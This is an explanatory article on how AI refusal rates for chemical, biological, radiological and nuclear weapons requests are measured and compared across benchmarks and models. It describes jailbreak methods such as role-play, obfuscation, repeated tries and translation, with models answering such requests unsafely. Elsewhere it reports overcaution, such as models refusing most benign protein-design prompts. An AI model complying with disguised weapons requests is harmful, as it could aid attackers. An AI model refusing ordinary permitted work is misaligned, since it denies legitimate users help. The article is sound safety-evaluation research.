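# Why commercial AI models differ in refusing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons requests

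## What a comparison of refusals measures

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build their language models to answer questions on almost any subject, but help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons is among the things they most want a model to decline. (Some researchers add explosives and write CBRNE.) Models differ widely in how often they decline such requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, put 398 high-risk biology requests to 52 models from ten developers. The strictest model declined 96.4% of them and the most permissive 5.6%.

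Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, separate the four kinds of weapon by how they do harm. Chemical weapons poison the body, biological weapons use living organisms or the toxins they make, radiological weapons spread ionising radiation or contamination, and nuclear weapons release the energy of fission or fusion. A CBRN request asks for help in getting, making or using one of these. Many questions on the same subjects are harmless, such as a student's question about how a vaccine works. Other requests involve dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate research and weapons work, so it is hard to say whether refusing them is right. Marshall and colleagues propose that models refuse almost everyone on a narrow set of catastrophic topics, answer questions about ordinary dual-use biology for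 verified scientists, and answer all other biology questions for anyone.

Developers say their worry is non-experts who have a motive but lack the training to turn scattered information into a plan. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks for managing such risks, and most included CBRN weapons among the main concerns. Many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary.

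### From the question to the answer

When someone asks a commercial model for help producing a dangerous pathogen, the service may first check the account, since a developer can reserve a less restricted model for people whose identity and employer it has verified. This check has little effect for most users. Marshall and colleagues note that nobody has yet systematically introduced verification by institution for biology.

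Next, an input classifier, which is a separate model, may check the request and block it if it looks dangerous. If the request passes, it reaches the language model itself. During refusal training, the developer rewarded this model for declining certain requests and often used disguised versions of them to teach it to decline those too. Some developers also remove hazardous material from the training data, so the model has less of it to reproduce. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, another monitor may read that reasoning. An output classifier can then check the finished answer and block it before the user sees it. The developer can also search its logs for suspicious use, but only after the user has received the answer.

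Bengio and colleagues call this layering defence-in-depth. One layer may catch what another misses, but they also cite research in which attackers got past several layers by designing an attack for each.

A refusal can therefore arise at the account check, at either classifier, in the model or in the monitor of its reasoning, and the user may see much the same apology each time. Software that calls the model through its API (the interface a developer offers to other programs) sometimes also receives a code showing that a filter stopped the exchange. Marshall and colleagues looked for that code first and had only the remaining answers judged on their text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 45.5% of their high-risk requests in May 2026 and 73.5% on 2 July. From the codes, they could tell that none of the May refusals came from the API but almost all of the July ones did. They attribute the rise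 to safeguards that Google changed after release. Someone who saw only the two percentages might have thought that Google had retrained the model.

Whether a model refuses a request can depend on how users access it, because some safeguards are in the model and others are in the service around it. The same model may be available through the developer's own API, a cloud reseller and a chat product, each with its own filters and system prompt (standing instructions to the model). A request blocked through one route may be answered through another. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine with no outside filter. A single study may mix these arrangements. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a safety test adapted to South Korea, evaluated models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro through commercial APIs and four Korean models on the researchers' own hardware.

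Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefusalBench* that much of the apparent difference between models comes from how they are accessed. They put 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and found that Anthropic's models refused far more often than most. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% fell under the same reason, a reference to safety policy, which they take as a sign of a few fixed templates rather than case-by-case reasoning. This is weak evidence on its own, since training can also produce a stock phrase. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts, however, every Anthropic refusal came back marked as filtered content, which is stronger evidence that the refusals came from the service rather than the model.

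The system prompt also had a large effect. When Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative wordings on five of the models, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

### Counting refusals and answers

The commonest figure in this field is the attack success rate (ASR), which Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, calculate as

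attack success rate = unsafe answers ÷ all harmful requests × 100%

The word "attack" covers a plain question as well as an elaborate trick. Two companion figures count refusals, one among the harmful requests and one among the harmless:

refusal rate = harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests × 100%

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests × 100%

In a hypothetical comparison, a tester gives two models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and counts every answer to a harmful request as unsafe.

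| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 40% |
| Over-refusal rate | 20% | 2% |
| Refusal rate minus over-refusal rate | 75 points | 58 points |

Model A looks better on the first measure and worse on the second. The last row shows one way to combine them, Youden's J, which is usually written as a fraction (here 0.75 and 0.58). Weidener and colleagues use it to rank models. A model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, but its J would also be zero, the same as for a model that answered everything. J gives a point of over-refusal the same weight as a point of missed refusal, but someone who worries more about a pandemic than about inconveniencing a student may reasonably weight them differently. Publishing both figures lets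 readers choose their own weighting. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for a model called Beam, which refused 64.6% of BioTIER's high-risk requests and answered 97.2% of its harmless ones.

The attack success rate and the refusal rate add up to 100% in the invented case, but often they don't. If ten of model B's forty answers were so vague that the tester did not count them as unsafe, its attack success rate would fall to 30% while its refusal rate stayed at 60%. Kumar and colleagues sorted responses into eight classes, five of them safe. The safe classes include asking the user a clarifying question and wandering off the topic, neither of which is a refusal in the ordinary sense. The unsafe classes include dangerous instructions with a warning attached and responses that only repeat harmful material from the request.

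The definition of "refusal" also varies between studies. On BioTIER, a response counts as a refusal if it replaces what the user wanted with general background or a safer alternative. Weidener and colleagues sort responses into five grades: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal, and responses that contain nothing usable. Across all their prompts, direct and indirect refusals make up 30.2% of responses. Adding partial compliance and unusable responses raises the figure to 47.3% for the same set of responses.

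Other researchers grade answers by degree instead of using a yes-or-no count. *ROK-FORTRESS* checks each answer against a list of harmful elements weighted by severity, then divides the weight of the elements present by the total weight of the list. If the weights on the list sum to 6, an answer containing two elements weighted 3 and 1 would score 0.67. Unlike a success rate, this score distinguishes an answer with a minor slip from one that gives full instructions.

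### What a model knows, what it will tell, and whether it helps

Three quantities are easy to confuse: how much dangerous knowledge a model has, how willing it is to share that knowledge, and whether what it shares makes a person better at doing harm, a gain that researchers call uplift.

Researchers measure a model's knowledge with tests such as multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology or problems in which the model must help troubleshoot laboratory work. Measuring uplift requires human participants. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, one group of non-experts wrote attack plans using ordinary internet search, another wrote them with a model, and a third wrote them without the model and then revised them with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The uplift is the difference in grades. A shocking answer from a model therefore doesn't show uplift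 by itself, because the same material may be easy to find online or the reader may be unable to use it.

The comparative studies of commercial models measure how willing the models are to answer. Marshall and colleagues state that their score records whether the requested information appears in the answer, not whether it is correct, complete or usable. They treat the score as an upper bound on access to information, because a refusal provides none and an answer may contain anything from nonsense to expert guidance. The bound holds only for people who ask plainly, because the test included no jailbreaks (ways of wording or arranging a request to get an answer the safeguards should have stopped).

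Refusal tests alone can't show which of two models is more dangerous. A weak model that answers every request, often wrongly, may help an attacker less than a very capable model that answers one in twenty.

### The parts of a comparison

Every published refusal rate depends on the prompts, how hard the testers tried to get an answer, the model version, how they accessed the model, and the judge (the person or program that classifies each response).

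Prompts that look alike in a summary may ask for very different things. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the requests in BioTIER, which holds that a general user should get no answer to the 398 high-risk ones. The main prompts in *RefusalBench* all have a legitimate research purpose, so refusing one may well be a mistake. They come in sets of three that pose the same design task for a human protein, for one from a serious pathogen, and for one from a tightly regulated agent or a toxin. Some collections contain requests that are hardly harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, went through the "harmful" prompts of a large jailbreaking study and found one asking for tips on adult dating apps, which a model would not be wrong to answer.

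Testers' effort includes both how they disguise a request and how many times they try it. Kumar and colleagues put every request in three forms: plain, obfuscated and wrapped in nested role-play. Repeating a request can be as effective as disguising it, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues analysed a real comparison involving that number of tries, in which one jailbreak scored 89% and another 31%. The first had been allowed 392 responses per request and the second only one response.

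A model's name does not always identify a fixed version. The models that Kumar and colleagues tested include `claude-opus-4-20250514`, which is a snapshot, or fixed, dated release, and `mistral-small-latest`, which is an alias for whatever version is current on the day. Results can shift even under a fixed name, because the service around the model can change, and Gemini was not the only case. In the same weeks of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost 15 percentage points on BioTIER's high-risk requests and xAI's Grok 4.20 lost 12, while Claude Opus 4.8 did not change. A result should therefore be reported with its date and access path as well as the model's name.

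The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses from two older open-weight models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The resulting attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama 2 appeared more vulnerable under one judge (4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3) but less vulnerable under another (3.5% against 7.7%). A human annotator found almost no difference between the models. The second judge had mistakenly flagged many of Llama 3's refusals as harmful, mostly refusals of requests about bombs or other weapons. The human labels aren't definitive either, because they come from one person, who counted weapons instructions as a success even if the steps would not work.

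Judges do damage even when they are equally accurate on every model. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with a formula. Let α be the true share of requests that get an unsafe answer, TPR the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. On average the judge will then report

measured attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, half of each system's answers are unsafe (α = 0.5), and the judge is right 80% of the time on both systems. Yet it reports 46% of answers as unsafe for one system and 60% for the other. To produce those figures, the judge must catch 76% of the first system's unsafe answers and wrongly flag 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system. The judge's errors account for the whole 14-point gap. They propose checking the judge by hand on each model separately and publishing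 the error rates, which studies of jailbreaking rarely do.

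## Ten models in 2025: the study that reported a range from 2% to 96%

*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, which Kumar and colleagues presented at a workshop of the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, tested ten commercial models in the second quarter of 2025. Human raters, not an automated judge, classified the answers. The reported attack success rates ranged from 2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 96% for `mistral-small-latest`, a small model from the French company Mistral. Kumar and colleagues concluded that effective safeguards are possible with current technology but that developers apply them unevenly. The 2% and the 96% are a best case and a worst case, and several other numbers in the paper conflict, but the gap between the two models remains very large after every correction.

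### How the test worked

All five authors work for Enkrypt AI, a company that sells security products for AI systems. They built a set of 200 harmful prompts, 50 each on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wanted to imitate a motivated person who has some technical skill and can reword a request, but has no weapons expertise or special facilities. Equal numbers of prompts ask for facts, the steps of a process, new ideas and help with synthesis. Kumar and colleagues generated the prompts with SAGE-RT, a method for producing synthetic test data that all five had helped to develop, whereas specialists wrote the requests in BioTIER.

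They took another 180 prompts from Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test for which experts wrote harmful prompts designed to get around refusals and paired each with a harmless one. The 180 prompts also cover explosives.

The researchers gave each model all 380 prompts in plain, obfuscated and role-play form, which produced 1,140 responses per model and 11,400 in all. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero and tried each form of a request only once. The reported rates are therefore probably lower than what a persistent person could achieve by asking again.

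Two raters labelled each response safe or unsafe and also sorted it into one of the eight classes. Where they disagreed, arbitration settled the label. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both raters called 57.1% of responses unsafe, the overall rate in the paper, they would agree by chance on about 51% of them (0.571² + 0.429²). A kappa of 0.87 would then mean they actually agreed on about 94%. That is high, but two raters who share a misunderstanding about chemistry will agree and both be wrong. The authors also give a single kappa for the whole study and do not say whether it refers to the two labels or the eight classes.

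### Results by form of request and type of weapon

The authors describe the following rates as medians across the ten models.

| Form of request | Own 200 prompts | 180 FORTRESS prompts |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| Obfuscated | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Nested role-play | 86.0% | 81.1% |

The FORTRESS prompts start from a much higher rate, presumably because experts had already written them to get past refusals. Obfuscating them made no detectable difference (p = 0.78).

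The rates for individual models changed more than the medians. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave unsafe answers to 27% of plain requests and 84% of role-play requests. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the rate rose from 17% to 86%. A tester using only plain requests would have ranked Llama 4 Maverick clearly ahead of GPT-4.1, but the two were almost equal in role-play.

Kumar and colleagues take these rises as a sign that safeguards match keywords and fail to recognise intent, but their own figures fit the keyword explanation badly. On the team's own prompts, obfuscation, the technique aimed at keyword filters, raised the median by only 18 points, while role-play raised it by 52. If keyword filters caused most of the refusals, obfuscation should have raised it more. It seems more likely that the models had learned to refuse requests resembling those in their refusal training and did not recognise the same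 request inside a story.

Some obfuscated requests may also have failed because the model could not understand them. Since irrelevant answers count as safe, such a model scores the same as one that understands the request and declines it. This would raise the safety scores of weaker models in particular.

Chemical requests drew the most unsafe answers (71.3%), followed by biological (65.7%), radiological (58.2%) and nuclear (55.1%). Biology came second even though Anthropic describes biological weapons as a major initial focus of its tests and safeguards. The order is hard to interpret because each domain has its own set of 50 prompts, and nobody checked that the sets were equally harmful. Models may be stricter about nuclear requests, or the nuclear prompts may have been more blatant.

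### Where the 2% and the 96% come from

The study tested ten models with three forms of request, giving thirty separate rates. Claude Opus 4's rate ranged from 2% to 28% depending on the form, and Mistral Small's from 89% to 96%. The headline range of 2% to 96% combines Claude Opus 4's lowest rate with Mistral Small's highest. The two models' overall rates, which appear only in the paper's conclusion, are 13% and 94%.

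Kumar and colleagues also repeatedly give the gap between the two models as 87 percentage points. This matches the difference between their lowest rates (89 − 2), but not the headline range (96 − 2 = 94) or the difference in overall rates (94 − 13 = 81). Since the paper says elsewhere that some models gave harmful content in reply to 89% of direct requests, 87 points is probably the gap on direct requests alone.

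Ratios are even less stable than differences. 96% is 48 times 2%, but 94% is only about seven times 13%. An earlier test by the company has the same problem. Euronews' *Mistral AI models 60 times more prone to generate child sexual exploitation* (2025) reports that Enkrypt AI found two other Mistral models 18 to 40 times more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce dangerous CBRN information. A model can't give unsafe answers more than 100% of the time, so a ratio of 18 is possible only if the safer model gave them less than 6% of the time. At that rate, a few more or fewer unsafe answers would change the ratio greatly.

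Luck in the choice of prompts cannot explain the gap. If a model would answer a certain share of all similar requests unsafely, a sample of 200 will miss that share by a little, and a confidence interval shows by how much. The Wilson interval is suited to shares near 0% or 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of prompts (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The reported 2% and 96% correspond to 4 and 192 unsafe answers.

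| | Unsafe answers | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, lowest | 4 of 200 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4, highest | 56 of 200 | 28% | 22.2% to 34.6% |
| Mistral Small, lowest | 178 of 200 | 89% | 83.9% to 92.6% |
| Mistral Small, highest | 192 of 200 | 96% | 92.3% to 98.0% |

Even in the comparison least favourable to Claude Opus 4, its highest rate is 61 percentage points below Mistral Small's lowest, and the intervals are far from overlapping.

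The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful because one method generated all of them from one list of topics. Many may be near-duplicates. If the 200 prompts contained only as much information as 50 independent ones, the intervals for the two headline figures would widen to 0.4–10.5% and 86.5–98.9%, but the conclusion would be the same.

### Numbers that conflict

Kumar and colleagues give an overall attack success rate of 57.1%, which is the mean of the three figures they call medians (33.8%, 51.5% and 86.0%). The mean of several medians is not necessarily the overall rate. If three models had rates of 0%, 10% and 80%, the median would be 10%, but 30% of all answers would be unsafe. Either the three figures are actually means, or 57.1% is not the share of answers that the raters judged unsafe.

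The rates by type of weapon do not resolve the question. The study's own set has the same number of prompts for each type, so if these rates were also shares of all the answers, they should average 57.1%, but they average 62.6%. They may include the FORTRESS prompts, since averaging the two sets in proportion to their size gives 62.4%, but the authors do not say so.

The significance test is also puzzling. The study used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares pairs of values, and reports p-values below 0.001 for nearly all the differences between forms of request. With ten pairs, one for each model, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 2¹⁰, or about 0.002, even if all ten rates rise. The study must have paired something other than models, such as individual prompts, or used a one-sided test.

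Another prominent figure is 92.9% for "enhancement" requests, which ask how to make a dangerous material more harmful. Enhancement is not one of the four kinds of request that the authors say they balanced. They give 92.9% as the rate for enhancement requests in general, but Enkrypt AI's *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models*, a page on the company's website, gives it as the worst case. The website's version is easier to believe, because only eight of the ten models exceeded 70% on these requests. For the average to reach 92.9%, the other two would have had to average almost 65% even if the eight had never refused. A median could be that high, but the authors do not describe the figure as a median.

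The total of 11,400 responses can't include the harmless FORTRESS prompts, since another 180 prompts in three forms would bring it to 16,800. Yet the authors report that role-play doubled the success rate on harmless prompts compared with asking plainly, and they don't explain what success means when the question is harmless. If it means any answer at all, the models answered at most half of the harmless questions when asked plainly, which would be severe over-refusal. If it means a dangerous answer, the raters found dangerous material in replies to harmless questions, and readers would need to know how the raters decided what was dangerous.

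The company also published different results for what appears to be an earlier round of the same study. In a July 2025 press release, Enkrypt AI (2025) described a test of ten models with 200 prompts and three levels of attack. The table combines the figures from that release and the company's web page.

| | Press release and web page | October paper |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, all models | 38.2% | 33.8% |
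| Role-play, all models | 81.7% | 86.0% |
| Highest rate on plain requests | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4, overall | 14.3% | 13% |
| Least safe model, overall | 84.3% (Magistral Medium) | 94% (Mistral Small) |
| Stated range | 18.9% to 84.3% | 2% to 96% |

The company's range of 18.9% to 84.3% excludes its own figure of 14.3% for Claude Opus 4. Most of the other differences are small enough to have come from a second round of testing or rating, and the new Mistral entry explains another. The difference for GPT-4.1 is harder to explain. Enkrypt AI gave it an overall rate of 72.8% in July. In the October paper, its rates are 27% on plain requests and 84% in role-play, so its average could not be much above 70% even if every obfuscated request had succeeded. The answers or the ratings must have changed in between. Kumar and colleagues posted the paper on 24 October 2025, and its public record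 lists no corrected version.

These conflicts are all much smaller than the gap between Claude Opus 4 and the Mistral models, but they make the smaller differences unreliable. For example, the study's three-point difference between radiological and nuclear knowledge is not enough to conclude that models' safeguards are weaker for radiological knowledge.

### Whether the models were comparable

Kumar and colleagues write that the models' safeguards differ "despite comparable capability levels". The claim matters to their argument because if two equally capable models refuse at very different rates, the developer of the weaker safeguards could presumably have done better. But Kumar and colleagues did not measure capability, and their choice of models makes the claim doubtful. Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's flagship in mid-2025, while Mistral Small was one of Mistral's smaller models. OpenAI's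 four entries include GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, two cheaper and less capable versions of GPT-4.1.

Capability also affects how much protection a developer thinks a model needs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections aimed narrowly at CBRN weapons, as a precaution because of the model's results on the company's own tests. A developer has less reason to add such protections to a small model if its answers would be of little use to an attacker. Part of the gap may therefore reflect developers' judgements about risk, and Mistral Small's 94% does not by itself show that Mistral misjudged the risk.

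Model size cannot fully explain the differences, though. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick were both large, yet both gave unsafe answers to more than four in five requests in role-play. In the July results, the least safe model was Magistral Medium, which is larger than Mistral Small and reasons before it answers. It was 70 points behind Claude Opus 4. A year later, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that four leading models differed widely under identical conditions.

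In the July release, Enkrypt AI published overall rates for six of its ten models, and most of the spread was between Anthropic's models and the rest. Anthropic's two models had rates of 14.3% and 19.7%, while the other four, from Meta, the Canadian company Cohere, OpenAI and Mistral, ranged from 63.1% to 84.3%.

All ten models in the October paper came from those five developers. None came from Google or xAI, although Kumar and colleagues list both companies' safety frameworks in their survey of the field. The study therefore cannot establish the best or worst rate in the industry, even for the spring of 2025.

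Two of the ten models are listed by alias, `gpt-4o` and `mistral-small-latest`, so the paper does not identify the exact Mistral version behind the 96%. This limits what the result can show about Mistral's later models. The paper's table of model specifications also lists no system prompt for any model and no host for the two Llama models, which several companies offer as a service. Both the system prompt and the host can affect refusal rates.

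### What the prompts and the raters could hide

Enkrypt AI had something to gain from alarming results. On a page of its *Research Reports*, it invites visitors to set up "enterprise-ready guardrails", and a finding that simple tricks work on most models helps advertise them. The company had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over Mistral, but it did have a reason to define unsafe answers broadly, and the study's definition includes answers that merely repeat the request. Kumar and colleagues do not publish how many unsafe answers fell into each class. They say only that Mistral's models more often gave harmful content without any warning, while Claude models tended to refuse at length and explain the ethics.

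The researchers shared their findings with the developers before publication but withheld the full set of prompts and the code for obfuscating them, to prevent misuse. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents anyone outside the company from checking whether the 200 requests deserved a refusal. If many were harmless, Mistral Small was right to answer those, and Claude Opus 4, which refused or deflected most of the set, was often wrong to decline. That would change which model looks better, but the difference between them would remain, because both received the same requests. The FORTRESS half is easier to check because Scale AI has published about half of its prompts.

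Rater error could in principle make equally safe models look this different, but the errors would have to be enormous. Suppose that half of each model's answers were truly unsafe. By the formula of Chouldechova and colleagues, raters would have to miss about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4's unsafe answers to arrive at 13%, even if they never flagged a safe one (0.26 × 50% = 13%). To arrive at 94% for Mistral Small, they would have to wrongly flag 88% of its safe answers, even if they caught every unsafe one (50% + 0.88 × 50% = 94%). The study does not report whether raters could see the models' names, so some bias is possible, but bias on that scale is unlikely.

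The study is therefore good evidence that in the spring of 2025 Claude Opus 4 was far less willing than Mistral Small to answer the same CBRN requests. It is weaker evidence for the authors' claim that "robust safety is an achievable engineering goal". In the condition where it did worst, Claude Opus 4 still gave unsafe answers to 28% of requests, even though the testers tried each one only once and used techniques that were already public. Its low rate on plain requests may also have come from a level of caution that made it refuse harmless requests, but the authors do not clearly report how often it did so.

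## Tests that also count refusals of harmless questions

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came close to refusing everything when Weidener and colleagues put their protein-design prompts to 19 models in May 2026. It had the highest refusal rate, 94.6%, but it also refused 91.5% of the prompts about ordinary human proteins. A tester who had sent only the riskier prompts would have taken it for one of the safest models. Claude Opus 4's low attack success rates in the study by Kumar and colleagues may likewise reflect general caution rather than good judgement. Testers can tell the two apart only by sending harmless prompts as well. Those prompts must resemble the harmful ones, or even a crude filter could separate them.

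### Paired prompts in FORTRESS

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, published the FORTRESS test in June 2025. Its public part contains 500 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, one harmful prompt asks for an updated plan of a famous robbery, while the harmless one asks only for the history. Of the 180 pairs in the CBRNE part, about 65 concern explosives, 47 radiological and nuclear weapons, 37 chemical weapons and 30 biological weapons. The other 320 pairs concern political violence, terrorism and crime.

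Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote the harmful prompts while trying out tricks on leading models between 24 March and 18 April 2025. A prompt tuned against one developer's model may work less well on another's, so the team divided its attempts about equally among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers. Nobody tuned the prompts against later models, so those models' scores may look better than they would under a fresh attack.

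Some early tests searched each answer for words such as "sorry", but a model may apologise in one paragraph and comply in the next. For FORTRESS, Scale AI had experts write four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt, asking whether the answer contains particular pieces of harmful content. Three models (OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer every question, and the majority decides. A fourth, GPT-4o mini, checks the responses to the harmless prompts, and the over-refusal score is the percentage that the model refused. The risk scores are

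risk score of one response = yes verdicts ÷ all questions × 100

average risk score = mean risk score over all harmful prompts

A response that gets a yes on two of the five questions scores 40. An average of 50 could mean that a model gave full help with half the prompts and none with the rest, or that it gave half of the harmful content every time. The score is therefore not an attack success rate and can't be compared with the rates in the Enkrypt AI study. All three judges are also among the models they graded. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the judges, ranks near the bottom, which would be unlikely if the panel strongly favoured its own members.

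The table gives each developer's best and worst risk scores on the leaderboard that Scale AI last updated on 19 September 2025, with over-refusal scores in brackets. The scores cover all the subject areas, not only CBRNE.

| Developer | Entries | Lowest average risk score | Highest average risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 13.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (21.1%) | 38.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (4.5%) |
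| OpenAI | 8 | 16.0, o3 (7.4%) | 59.2, GPT-4.1 mini (1.4%) |
| Meta | 4 | 20.6, Llama 3.1 405B (6.0%) | 44.8, Llama 3.3 70B (2.2%) |
| Google | 4 | 50.6, Gemini 1.5 Flash (4.5%) | 61.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version (1.6%) |
| Mistral | 1 | 56.1, Mixtral 8x22B (2.8%) | same |
| Alibaba | 1 | 56.4, Qwen 2.5 72B (1.2%) | same |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 74.4, DeepSeek R1 (0.5%) | same |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score in the table but refused a fifth of the harmless prompts. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused far fewer, but its risk score was almost three times as high. Claude Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both measures, with a risk score of 27.6 and refusals of only 2.5% of harmless prompts. General caution therefore probably does not explain Claude Opus 4's low rates in the Enkrypt AI study. Developers also do not all face the same trade-off, since Gemini 1.5 Flash did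 worse than Claude Opus 4 on both measures.

Models from the same company can differ as much as models from different companies. OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini, which reason before answering, had risk scores below 22, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions scored between 47 and 59.

A model may do much better or worse on weapons than on fraud, so its combined score is a poor guide to how it handles CBRNE requests. In the June 2025 paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a combined risk score of 14.09 and DeepSeek R1 had 78.05. CBRNE prompts make up 36% of the set. If all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmful content came from those prompts, its CBRNE score would be 14.09 ÷ 0.36, or 39.1. If DeepSeek R1 scored 100 on the other 64%, its CBRNE score would be (78.05 − 64) ÷ 0.36, or 39.0. So even a 64-point gap does not quite guarantee which model has the lower CBRNE score. This extreme case is very unlikely,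 but a gap of ten or twenty points could easily disappear or reverse on CBRNE prompts alone.

The leaderboard's scores differ somewhat from the paper's, probably because they cover more prompts. Scale AI also keeps a private set, which brings the total to about 1,010. An over-refusal score based on only the 500 public prompts must be a multiple of 0.2%, but the leaderboard includes scores of 1.09% and 2.87%, which match 11 and 29 refusals out of 1,010. However, a caption on the September page attributes the scores to the public prompts alone.

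Scale AI has since added newer models, and its current leaderboard has eleven more scores than the September copy. Meta's Muse Spark scored 20.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning switched off, scored 20.5, each with a margin of error of about three points. Eight of the eleven scores are between 12 and 21, and the other three are 29.8, 41.1 and 51.1. None is lower than the 8.2 that headed the September list. Not all newer models have strong safeguards, even against prompts that red-teamers wrote for models of early 2025.

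### The same prompts in Korean

In May 2026, the company and the Korea AI Safety Institute published *ROK-FORTRESS*, which reuses 739 of the English pairs and adds 496 new ones. Of its 1,235 harmful prompts, 389 concern CBRNE weapons. Translators put every prompt into Korean. For the 670 prompts tied to particular places or institutions, they also replaced American references with Korean ones, so each of these prompts has four versions, one for each combination of language and setting. Comparing the versions separates the effect of language from that of setting.

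In *ROK-FORTRESS*, the risk scores of 14 models fell by an average of about 10 points when prompts were in Korean and about 4 points when they had a Korean setting. On CBRNE prompts, using Korean lowered the score by 7.9 points. Mistral Large 3 had the largest drop, at 28 points. Earlier research had found that translating a harmful request into a less common language often weakens refusals, and the researchers had expected a Korean setting to have a similar effect.

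Some of this was indiscriminate caution, since refusals of harmless prompts also rose in Korean, roughly doubling in some cases. But twelve of the fourteen models also included less harmful content in the answers they did give, which extra refusals cannot explain.

The researchers then removed the disguises from the prompts and asked for the same things in a sentence or two. Models complied with 9.6% of these direct requests on average, and the average difference between Korean and English almost disappeared. But the five closed commercial models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, and the five international open-weight models complied 6.0 points more often. Much of the open-weight models' apparent safety in Korean therefore came from the disguises, which red-teamers had refined in English against American models and which worked less well in translation.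 The original FORTRESS prompts may also become less effective as models change, so a falling score on an old set of prompts is weak evidence of stronger safeguards.

Over-refusal also interfered with the grading. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge the team tried, but it refused so often that it gave verdicts on only 77.4% of the material.

### Youden's J in RefusalBench

Scale AI leaves readers to weigh risk against over-refusal, whereas Weidener and colleagues combine two refusal rates into a single number. Their 141 prompts form 47 matched triples, each with a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target. They sent each prompt to each model five times and had judge models from other companies vote on the responses. Their strict refusal rate, which counts both direct and indirect refusals, ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Across all models,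 it was 20.0% for benign targets, 33.6% for borderline ones and 41.8% for dual-use ones.

To calculate Youden's J, the refusal rate minus the over-refusal rate, the paper takes the first rate from the dual-use prompts and the second from the benign ones. For xAI's Grok 4.20 and for Kimi K2.6, this gives

Grok 4.20: 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787

Kimi K2.6: 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038

Grok 4.20 ranks seventh on overall refusal rate (46.3%) but first on J. Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate but a J close to zero, because it refuses nearly everything regardless of the target.

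On the public results page, however, Weidener and colleagues give Grok 4.20 a J of 0.97. The page calculates the first rate in J from the separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts. Grok 4.20 refused all 75 attempts on that set, so its J is 1.000 − 0.030 = 0.970. The page calls this the paper's headline metric. The paper reports both versions but bases its conclusions on the dual-use one, which produces a considerably different ranking.

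| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Plainly harmful refused | J, dual-use | J, plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.677 | 0.677 |
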